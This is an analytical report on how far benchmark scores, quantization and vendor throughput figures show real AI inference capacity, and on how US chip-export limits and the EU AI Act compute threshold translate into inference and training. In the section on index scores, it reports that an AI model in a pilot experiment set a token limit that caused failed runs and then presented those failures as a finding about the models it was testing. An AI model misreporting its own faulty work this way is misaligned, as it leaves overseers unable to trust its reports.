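The estimate that the work a chip can do at a fixed capability roughly triples each year depends on test scores. It assumes that two models with the same score can do the same work, even if one is far smaller and cheaper. Throughput figures also assume that a model's answers stay as good after an operator reduces its numerical precision and tunes its software for speed. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate includes tasks that the chips can't complete.

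### Why equal scores can hide unequal ability

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using its questions, by training it on many similar problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a high-school student specifically for the SAT.

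Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch acknowledges that the index overrates models whose developers have optimised for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. The threefold estimate comes from open models, so it is especially vulnerable to this error.

Price studies look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so they tend to select models whose scores overstate their ability. Suppose small models reach a score six months before they have the ability it is supposed to indicate. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the real ability costs 3.6 times (the square root of 13) as much as the study reports. This distorts the estimated yearly rate of decline only if the gap grows or shrinks, because a constant gap makes every year's price too low by the same factor.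 A long price series is therefore more reliable than a comparison between one early model and one cheap recent model, such as the one that gives the 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond.

Evaluators can check for contamination by testing a model on material too new for it to have seen much of. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At each game's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of runs in the original and 35 percent in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that had only memorised strategy guides for the old game should have struggled with the new one.

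Saturation is a different problem, in which the best models all score so well that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) covers 60 text benchmarks and finds that age and scale strongly predict saturation, while private test sets make little difference. Keeping questions secret guards against contamination but doesn't stop models from improving. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) started with 56 benchmarks and dropped four because the top model was barely ahead of the median one. It dropped another four because question format affected model rankings, though that check compared only three models.

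Near 0 or 100 percent, models of very different ability get almost the same score. If a price study sets its threshold at 97 percent, a cheap model with much less ability than the threshold is meant to require can reach it with a little luck or some training on similar questions. Scores in the middle of the range are more reliable. For its subject indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks.

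Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed and could not find enough information on the other four.

Small distilled models raise a further doubt because their ability can be uneven. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled reasoning models on six variations of one simple problem. All six have the same structure, so a model that can solve the problem in general should do about equally well on each, but success rates differed widely. Still, reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters did far better on these problems than the largest conventional models. The efficiency gain was real, but an average score would have hidden how unreliable the models were. These models date from mid-2025, but Epoch AI gave its warning about brittle distilled models in February 2026.

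Unreliability matters most in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes 37 percent of the time. One that gets 97 percent right finishes 5 percent of the time. The two models would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. (Real agents can notice and repair some errors, which narrows the gap.)

### Index scores and finished work

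Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on the ECI.

Epoch AI had run a similar test on earlier models in October. The 11 tasks included graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one unaided attempt at each task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the marking criteria, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit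 so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test.

An estimate of completed tasks can't use the 65 percent, because most of the credit came from work that a person still had to fix. The test also makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt, leaving only tasks that models had not yet mastered. The 11 tasks also come from one research group, so they are weak evidence of how models would perform in call centres or software firms.

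The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work and measures how often human judges rate an AI's finished freelance project at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic was reporting 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

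The ECI puts these models in a similar order. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each stood at 169 in October, five points below Fable 5.2's later score. So a capability index can help with ranking models, but it doesn't show how many tasks they can finish: a difference of about 3 percent in the index went with a doubling in accepted projects. (Epoch AI revised its method between the two readings, so the five-point gap is approximate.)

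Scores also depend on how much text a model may generate. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, whose index Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 65. To get that score, the model generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. An analyst who pairs the score of 65 with the chip time of a brief reply would underestimate the chip time needed to achieve that score.

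### Quality losses from shorter numbers

Quantization makes a model faster, but it can make answers worse or longer. Studies call it "weight-only" when only the parameters are stored in fewer bits. Other forms also store the intermediate results and the KV cache in fewer bits.

Moderate quantization reduces accuracy only slightly. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found no loss of accuracy when reasoning models used 8 bits for both parameters and intermediate results. Reducing only the parameters, or only the KV cache, to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 1 percent or less. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found larger drops on reasoning tests than on general ones, especially on hard problems with long solutions, such as those in the mathematics competition AIME 2025. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 4 bits, most of the drops on reasoning tests were still under 4 points.

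Rounding a model's weights to 3 bits can worsen its performance enough to cancel out the saving. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared two common rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. Dividing the average answer length in tokens by the share of correct answers gives the tokens needed per correct answer.

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
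|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,200 | 6,100 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 9,500 |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 49,800 |

The AWQ version needs 8.2 times as many tokens per correct answer as the original. Its parameters are 5.3 times smaller, at 3 bits each instead of 16. Even if the chips produced tokens 5.3 times as fast, they would deliver about a third fewer correct answers per hour, while a throughput test would show a fivefold gain.

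Larger models lose less accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 4 percent of its average accuracy under the same 3-bit method, so these results are a poor guide to the loss in a trillion-parameter model.

"4-bit" can mean that only a model's parameters are stored in 4 bits, or that its intermediate results are too. With 4-bit parameters alone, the chip reads less from memory but still does its arithmetic on longer numbers. It can reach the 4-bit speed on its specification sheet only if the intermediate results are also 4-bit. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found that 4-bit parameters alone barely changed accuracy or reasoning length, but that reasoning consistently grew longer when parameters, intermediate results and cache were all at 4 bits. An estimate is therefore too high if it combines the speed of 4-bit arithmetic with the quality measured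 when only the parameters are 4-bit. This is less of a concern for a model released in a native 4-bit format, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it has no higher-precision original to fall short of, though its arithmetic and cache settings still matter.

There is less evidence on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) points out that the earlier evidence suggesting that quantization does little harm there came from a single study, which averaged results over inputs as short as 8,000 tokens. That average can hide losses that appear only above 64,000 tokens, a length many agent sessions reach.

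### One model, many providers

Anyone can host an open model, so the same name can refer to services that behave differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) cites earlier work on the possibility that providers quantize, watermark or fine-tune the model they advertise.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, and their estimated energy per correct answer differed by a factor of 6.2. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems. Chance could explain much of that range unless each service took the test many times. The energy gap is too wide to attribute to chance, although energy use was modeled rather than metered.

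Different outputs don't prove that a provider has degraded the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes sending the same 2,000 prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B and comparing their tokens with those of a 16-bit reference copy. Some services diverged from the reference much more than others. Heavy quantization can cause divergence, but so can harmless differences in how the software divides text into tokens or formats a conversation.

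Comparing a service with others that offer the same model is cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 services on OpenRouter, covering 14 open models. Providers listed precisions from 16 bits down to 4, or gave none, and prices for a single model differed by up to thirtyfold. The audit put 96 questions to each service four times and compared its answers with those of other providers of the same model. All 36,918 calls cost $7.20. A check like this can flag a service whose answers differ from the others', but someone still has to test whether they are worse.

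For price studies, this is a reason to distrust the cheapest offer. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price on the market, and the provider charging it may not have served the version of the model that earned the benchmark score.

### How the throughput benchmarks differ

MLPerf, InferenceX and AA-AgentPerf all measure how fast systems run models, but they give vendors different kinds of freedom.

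| | MLPerf Inference | InferenceX, including AgentX | AA-AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Vendors and cloud companies, under MLCommons' rules | SemiAnalysis | Artificial Analysis, on systems that vendors submit |
| Workload | Set tasks for each model, at several speed requirements | Fixed-length requests, and replayed agent sessions with synthetic text | Replayed coding sessions with real text |
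| Accuracy check | Minimum accuracy for closed-division entries, and peer review | Check on every published result | None in the methodology |
| Vendor tuning | Vendors choose the system, the tests and the software | Public settings, to which vendors contribute | Vendors tune on sample sessions, while the test set stays private |

insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes MLPerf as open-source and peer-reviewed. The industry is closely involved: MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* lists staff from Nvidia and Dell as chairs of the groups that created new tests. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, only Nvidia entered every test in version 6.0 of April 2026. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, and Google did not enter its newest chip.

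The system with the highest total throughput in MLPerf may not have the highest throughput per chip. NVIDIA reported about 2.49 million tokens per second on the DeepSeek-R1 offline test and 1.56 million on the server test. The system used four GB300 racks, or 288 chips, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*, which works out to about 8,700 tokens per second per chip offline and 5,400 on the server test. In the same round, Nebius used a single rack and got 9,821 per chip offline and 8,064 on the server test.

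SemiAnalysis says companies often submit software that was built for a benchmark and that customers never run. For InferenceX, it mostly uses the standard public releases and recommended settings. Quilici and colleagues say they validate accuracy on every result. Vendors still have some influence, since Nvidia and AMD engineers contributed to AgentX and Nvidia maintains the program that generates its traffic. The settings and logs are public, so a rival can at least look for unfair treatment.

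Artificial Analysis built AA-AgentPerf from sessions in which three open models worked on problems in real code. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, vendors receive 500 sample sessions for tuning but can't see the test sessions, which makes it harder to tune for particular prompts. The benchmark measures speed, latency, throughput and power but doesn't test the answers, so a vendor that quantized too far would not lose points for wrong answers.

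Neither agent benchmark measures completed work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* states that such tests do not grade whether an agent fixed the bug. AgentX could not grade this anyway, because it replays the lengths and timing of recorded sessions with synthetic text. It also forces the model to write exactly as many tokens as the recording, so it cannot show whether quantization makes answers longer. Synthetic text may also distort the gain from speculative decoding, which depends on how well a small model can guess the next words.

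### Why single-turn tests mislead about agents

The common single-turn test sends unrelated requests with 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output, while agents mostly resend text that is already in the cache. At AgentX's medians of 140,000 input tokens and 99.2 percent possible reuse, a request has only 1,120 tokens of new input, about a seventh of the single-turn figure. But on Kimi K2.6, the agent request's KV cache takes 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 0.3 for the single-turn request. The single-turn test therefore overstates how much arithmetic agent requests need and understates how much memory they need, so it can rank two chips in the wrong order.

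Single-turn tests also miss what happens between requests, because they have no history from earlier turns. While an agent waits for a program to run, its cache has to be stored somewhere. When the agent resumes, the operator's software must send the request to a server that can reach that cache. If it picks the wrong server, the chips have to process all 140,000 tokens again, 125 times as much input as with the cache.

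Artificial Analysis counts cached input as throughput in its replay tests, so dividing that throughput by the tokens in a reply would greatly overstate the number of replies. For example, suppose a request has 27,000 input tokens, the benchmark's average, with 95 percent of them cached, and the reply has 500 tokens. The benchmark throughput would include all 27,500 tokens, but the chips would process only 1,850 new ones, about a fifteenth as many.

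### A checklist for accepting a figure

In June 2026, NVIDIA announced that its GB300 rack ran "up to 20x more agents per megawatt" than its older Hopper chips, based on AA-AgentPerf. The announcement later repeats the claim without "up to". The table lists what an analyst needs to know before using any such figure and assesses this one on each point.

| Item | What to ask for | The 20-fold claim |
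|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version | Not in the headline; DeepSeek V4 Pro in the detailed results |
| Precision | Bits for parameters, arithmetic and cache, on both systems | Not in the headline |
| Workload | Input and output lengths, and the share from the cache | Replayed coding sessions, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens |
| Speed | Minimum tokens per second for each user | Set speed targets, but the headline doesn't give one |
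| Inference budget | Reasoning effort and any limit on output | Maximum effort and 16,000 tokens per request, in the November rules |
| Accuracy check | A test score at the same settings | None in the methodology |
| Date | When the test ran, and with which software | June 2026, under rules that have since changed |

The claim is hard to check against newer results because the benchmark's rules changed. In June, as Wccftech described, the benchmark used speed targets drawn from commercial services. By November, Artificial Analysis was instead publishing curves of total throughput against speed. Its megawatt figures cover only the chips and their memory, not cooling or the rest of the data centre.

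The missing accuracy check probably matters less than the unstated speed target. If the GB300's settings did as much harm as 3-bit GPTQ did on MATH-500, and the older chips' answers were unaffected, the GB300 would need 56 percent more tokens per correct answer and its advantage would fall from 20-fold to about 13-fold. The speed target could change the ratio much more if it was close to the older system's limit. An analyst could reasonably use the claim as evidence of a more than tenfold advantage per megawatt of chip power for coding agents at that speed, but not as a conversion rate for a whole stock of chips.

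## Testing a limit on chips

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to ship AI chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. To find out how much inference that total allows, an analyst has to convert it into chips and then into tokens.

### What the rule counts

Chinese companies could previously rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule narrows this gap by regulating shipments of the chips instead of their rental.

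*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one such arrangement. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got access to the chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary that was a customer of the British data-centre company Nscale. At 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s total 72 million TPP, six times the new limit. Using a Singaporean subsidiary would not exempt ByteDance from the rule, because the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

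Going over the limit is allowed with a licence. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, and data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* adds that the exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, video or code. The legal status of two identical racks can therefore differ depending on the software they run, which an inspector can't determine from a specification sheet.

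The rule covers advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster point out that it also covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers would need a licence before switching chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

Accounts of the rule differ on which chips go into the total. TechPowerUp says the total covers every accelerator in the facility, while both law firms say it covers the computing power the data centre provides to the listed companies. For a site with 10,000 H100s that rents 100 of them to a Chinese firm, the total would be 158 million on the first reading and 1.6 million on the second. The second fits the official text better, since BIS refers to "a significant volume of computing power" provided to the foreign company. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment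 on how the agency adds up the total, so the method may still change.

BIS also adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5 million TPP at each of three sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 15 million and the suppliers need a licence. Otherwise the sites are counted separately, and each is well under the limit.

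The limit restrains a large training run more than a large inference service. Splitting chips between sites seriously hinders training because all the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. For inference, each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer its own users, so three unlinked sites will produce nearly as many tokens as one large site. The operator loses some efficiency because requests queued at one site can't use idle chips at another without the kind of workload balancing that would link the sites.

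An earlier rule would have avoided this problem by applying its limit to whole countries. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for each capped country as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, with double that for countries whose governments gave the United States certain assurances. The basic quota would have allowed about 13,200 GB300s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

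### Converting the limit into chips

BIS does not publish an official TPP for each chip, so exporters calculate it from the manufacturer's data sheet. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

H100 and H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

GB200: 10,000 × 4 = 40,000

GB300: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Dividing 12,000,000 by these figures gives about 758 H100s or H200s, 300 GB200s or 200 GB300s. For the B200, which SemiAnalysis lists at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, the result is about 333 chips.

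These numbers are easy to get wrong by a factor of two. TPP uses the ordinary "dense" speed, not the doubled speed that Nvidia lists for data with zeros to skip. Using the doubled speed for the H100 would give a limit of 379 chips. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module that contains two of these processors, and only 150 modules fit under the limit.

Operators mostly buy GB200s and GB300s in racks of 72, so in practice they approach the limit one rack at a time. Four GB200 racks come to 11.5 million TPP, and a fifth would exceed the limit. Two GB300 racks come to 8.6 million, and a third would take the total to almost 13 million.

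### How much inference fits under the limit

The table applies the earlier formulas for Kimi K2.6, with Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, to each of these chip stocks. The H100s and H200s run in servers of eight and compute at 8-bit precision. Every reply is 1,000 tokens long. Short inputs are 8,000 tokens of new text, and long inputs are 128,000 tokens, 99 percent of which are already cached.

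| Chip | Chips at the limit | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Output tokens per second, short inputs | Output tokens per second, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 2,540 | 520,000 | 35,000 |
| H200 | 758 | 3,640 | 990,000 | 125,000 |
| GB200 | 300 | 2,400 | 2,000,000 | 145,000 |
| GB300 | 200 | 1,600 | 1,500,000 | 98,000 |

These estimates are for slow work, in which each user gets at least 10 tokens per second. They are optimistic, because published measurements for the GB200 were a tenth to a quarter of what the same formulas predicted. The comparison between chips is more useful than the totals, though the error may vary by chip.

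The H100's result for long inputs shows how the calculation works. A server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 500, which leaves room for the caches of 31 requests at 4.5 gigabytes each. To produce one token for each request, the chips have to read everything in memory, which takes 80 milliseconds at 30 percent of peak bandwidth. The fixed delay adds 5 milliseconds, so the server produces 31 tokens every 85 milliseconds, or about 366 per second. The limit allows 95 such servers, for a total of about 35,000 tokens per second.

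At the same TPP, output varies about fourfold on both short and long inputs. The H200 produces more than the H100 because it has more room for caches. The GB200 produces about twice as much as the H200 on short inputs because it can do 4-bit arithmetic, which TPP counts at half weight. It loses most of that advantage on long inputs, where memory bandwidth matters most.

An operator at the limit would get less from the GB300 than from the GB200 on both workloads, even though the GB300 is newer and faster. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300's TPP is 50 percent higher, so the limit allows a third fewer chips and therefore a third less total bandwidth. An operator who wanted to run as much slow inference as possible under this rule would have a reason to buy the GB200.

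The comparison changes when the work requires faster replies. By the same formulas, a server of eight H200s needs 43 milliseconds just to read Kimi K2.6's parameters once, so no user can get more than about 21 tokens per second. The maximum for the H100 is 15. If the work requires 35 tokens per second, both chips are too slow unless the operator spreads the model over more servers or uses speculative decoding. The GB200s would still produce about 1.7 million tokens per second on short inputs and 116,000 on long ones.

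Measurements at higher speeds show larger differences than the table does. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek-R1 come to 56,000 tokens per second for 758 H100s and 744,000 for 758 H200s. The H200 site would generate 13 times as many tokens per second as the H100 site, though both would have the same TPP. On AA-AgentPerf, the test of coding agents, 758 H200s could run about 1,060 agents at once, and 200 GB300s could run about 11,500.

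The gap may be wider at the highest speeds. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of the tests by Patel and colleagues, Blackwell racks reach up to roughly 100 times the H100's throughput when each user needs very fast replies. If that ratio is per chip and holds for the GB300, 200 GB300s would have about 26 times the throughput of 758 H100s. The 100-fold ratio is a maximum from a second-hand account, so it shows only that the gap may exceed the factor of 13.

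BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives China's military modernization and surveillance as the reason for the original chip controls. The fourfold range in the table is the better guide for surveillance that can run overnight. An automated cyberattack against active defenders may need fast replies, so the wider range from the agent tests is more relevant.

### The H20 and the H200

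A chip designer can deliberately widen the gap between a chip's TPP and its inference capacity. Nvidia sold China the H800 to stay within the US controls of October 2022, which depended partly on link speed. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with limits based on TPP and TPP per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just below one of the rule's cut-offs at 2,400. The H20 does 85 percent fewer of these operations per second than the H100 but has about a fifth more memory and memory bandwidth. Somala's *Ban the H20* lists 96 gigabytes and 4.0 terabytes per second.

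Somala reports that the H20's peak output was 20 percent higher than the H100's and that each token took 25 percent less time in small batches. The advantage in output almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth, as the formulas predict when the arithmetic units are mostly waiting for data. But in the DeepSeek tests described earlier, an H20 server generated only 39 percent as many tokens as one of DeepSeek's own H800 servers.

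Batch size probably explains most of that difference. DeepSeek's batches were very large, so arithmetic speed mattered more. Its models also keep an unusually small KV cache. Somala says this design cuts cache size by more than 90 percent and shifts work on short and medium inputs from memory towards arithmetic. For prefill of new text, which is limited by arithmetic speed, an H20 should manage only about 15 percent of the H100's speed. One H20 can therefore be worth anything from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s, and its TPP corresponds to the lowest of those values.

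Somala cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. Epoch AI estimates that spending on H20s that year was about $12 billion. At the price of roughly $12,500 that its figures imply, this is close to a million chips. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s by TPP, but 1.2 million for small-batch decode.

Somala wanted the government to restrict the H20 quickly, because inference chips stay useful for years and China could keep using any it had already bought. Somala also argued that efficient Chinese models could make up for a shortage of hardware. By this argument, with a fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. The factor of 30 is doubtful because it is based on DeepSeek-R1 costing about 27 times less than OpenAI's o1, and prices reflect profit margins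 as well as efficiency. DeepSeek also released its model and described its methods, so American companies could copy much of whatever technical advantage it had.

The policy then changed several times within a year. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so officials were no longer relying on TPP alone. In July they said they would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly spending fall from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.9 billion in the second and $0.2 billion in the third.

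In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The January 2026 rule that put this into effect combined the bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second with a TPP limit of 21,000. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that meet both limits. The limits seem to fit the MI325X closely, since it has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

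So far, the bandwidth condition has excluded little that the TPP condition would have let through. The GB200, for example, fails both. The bandwidth condition would matter if Nvidia again cut a chip's processing performance while keeping its memory bandwidth high, as it did with the H20. A chip with the GB200's memory and half its processing performance would have a TPP of 20,000 and pass a test based on TPP alone, but its bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second would fail the January test.

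The January rule has no condition for memory size, even though memory size is probably the main reason for the H200's 13-fold lead over the H100 on DeepSeek-R1.

The November 2026 limit uses TPP alone, so it doesn't account for designs like the H20's, which combine low TPP with high memory bandwidth. The limit would allow 600 of the hypothetical chips with half the GB200's arithmetic, and these would have twice the total memory bandwidth of 300 GB200s. If the rule counted H20s, it would allow 5,067 of them. By the method used for the table, they would produce about 990,000 tokens per second on short inputs, the same as the H200s, and about 320,000 on long ones, nine times as many as the H100s. In practice, H20s probably don't count towards the limit at all, because their TPP is too low for the export category it covers.

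### The case for TPP

TPP is more practical than any measure of inference. An exporter can calculate it from a data sheet before shipping a chip, and a customs officer or a court can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. A limit in tokens per second would have to specify a model, a workload and a reply speed, none of which the legal definition of TPP mentions, and companies would have good reason to argue over each one.

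Under a limit based on measured throughput, a chip's rating would also change with every software update. One set of improvements tripled the B300's output on DeepSeek V4 Pro in less than a week, so a data centre could go over such a limit within days without installing any new chips. TPP stays the same for the life of the hardware, so a supplier needs to check a shipment only once unless the customers change.

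TPP also tracks inference fairly well in some comparisons. *AI Inference*, a copy of Nvidia's results from MLPerf version 5.1, lists 289,712 tokens per second for 72 GB200s and 420,659 for 72 GB300s on the DeepSeek-R1 offline test. At those rates, 300 GB200s would produce 1.21 million tokens per second and 200 GB300s 1.17 million. The two stocks have the same total TPP, and their output differs by only 3 percent. This comparison avoids most of the usual distortions because both chips come in racks of 72 with similar links and the offline test sets no minimum speed per user.

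The agreement is weaker when each user needs a minimum speed, even for closely related chips. In SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 333 B200s were about 55 percent ahead of 222 B300s at 75 tokens per second per user, but 10 percent behind at 100. Errors of that size would matter little to a rule that only decides who has to apply for a licence, because nobody sets such a threshold to within 50 percent.

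The H20 and comparisons between chip generations, where errors reach a factor of ten, are a better argument against relying on TPP alone. But these cases don't show that regulators need benchmarks, because memory bandwidth and memory size are on the same data sheet as peak arithmetic, and the January rule already includes bandwidth. If a limit included both, exporters would have to do a few more multiplications. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also includes communication between chips, which is harder to define in law because it depends on how an operator connects the hardware.

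### Training and diversion

BIS describes the limit in the November rule as a way to keep chips out of data centres that could train or run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. TPP is a more suitable measure for training than for decode, because large training runs keep the arithmetic units much busier. Somala puts typical use at 30 to 50 percent of peak in training and about 10 percent in decode.

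At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, a site at the limit would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or about half as long with 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a leading model at one rented site in a useful time, but the same site could run thousands of coding agents with a model that someone else had trained.

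The rule is also meant to stop diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. This part of the rule applies to any number of chips, so the 12,000,000 figure is irrelevant to it.

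Diversion could easily outweigh any error in converting chips to tokens. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, each drawing 1.25 kilowatts as in a large cluster, there would be 1.2 million of them, about 1,600 times the limit for a single data centre. Newer chips draw more power, so the real number is probably lower.

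Their evidence includes trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it first sent them, so the gap includes servers that travelled through a third country. Many of those could be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues argue that a meaningful share contain AI chips because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. These values are good evidence that some AI servers took this route, but they don't establish how many. The 1.5-gigawatt total also relies on private sources.

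No measure of inference capacity would help with these chips, since they are missing from the count. The limit also leaves out some chips that are used openly. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

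## Testing a threshold on training FLOP

Unlike the November chip limit, which applies whatever model the chips run, the EU AI Act's threshold depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model, not on how many chips later run it.

### What the EU threshold triggers

Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before the model exists.

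The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can contest the classification with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't do so by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

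These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

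The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An internal note put a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as in force.

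California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure as the revoked federal order. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that California combines this figure with a revenue threshold to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements.

### What counts towards the total

Developers may estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, and the guidelines describe two. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For a dense model, it can instead use an approximation:

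training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

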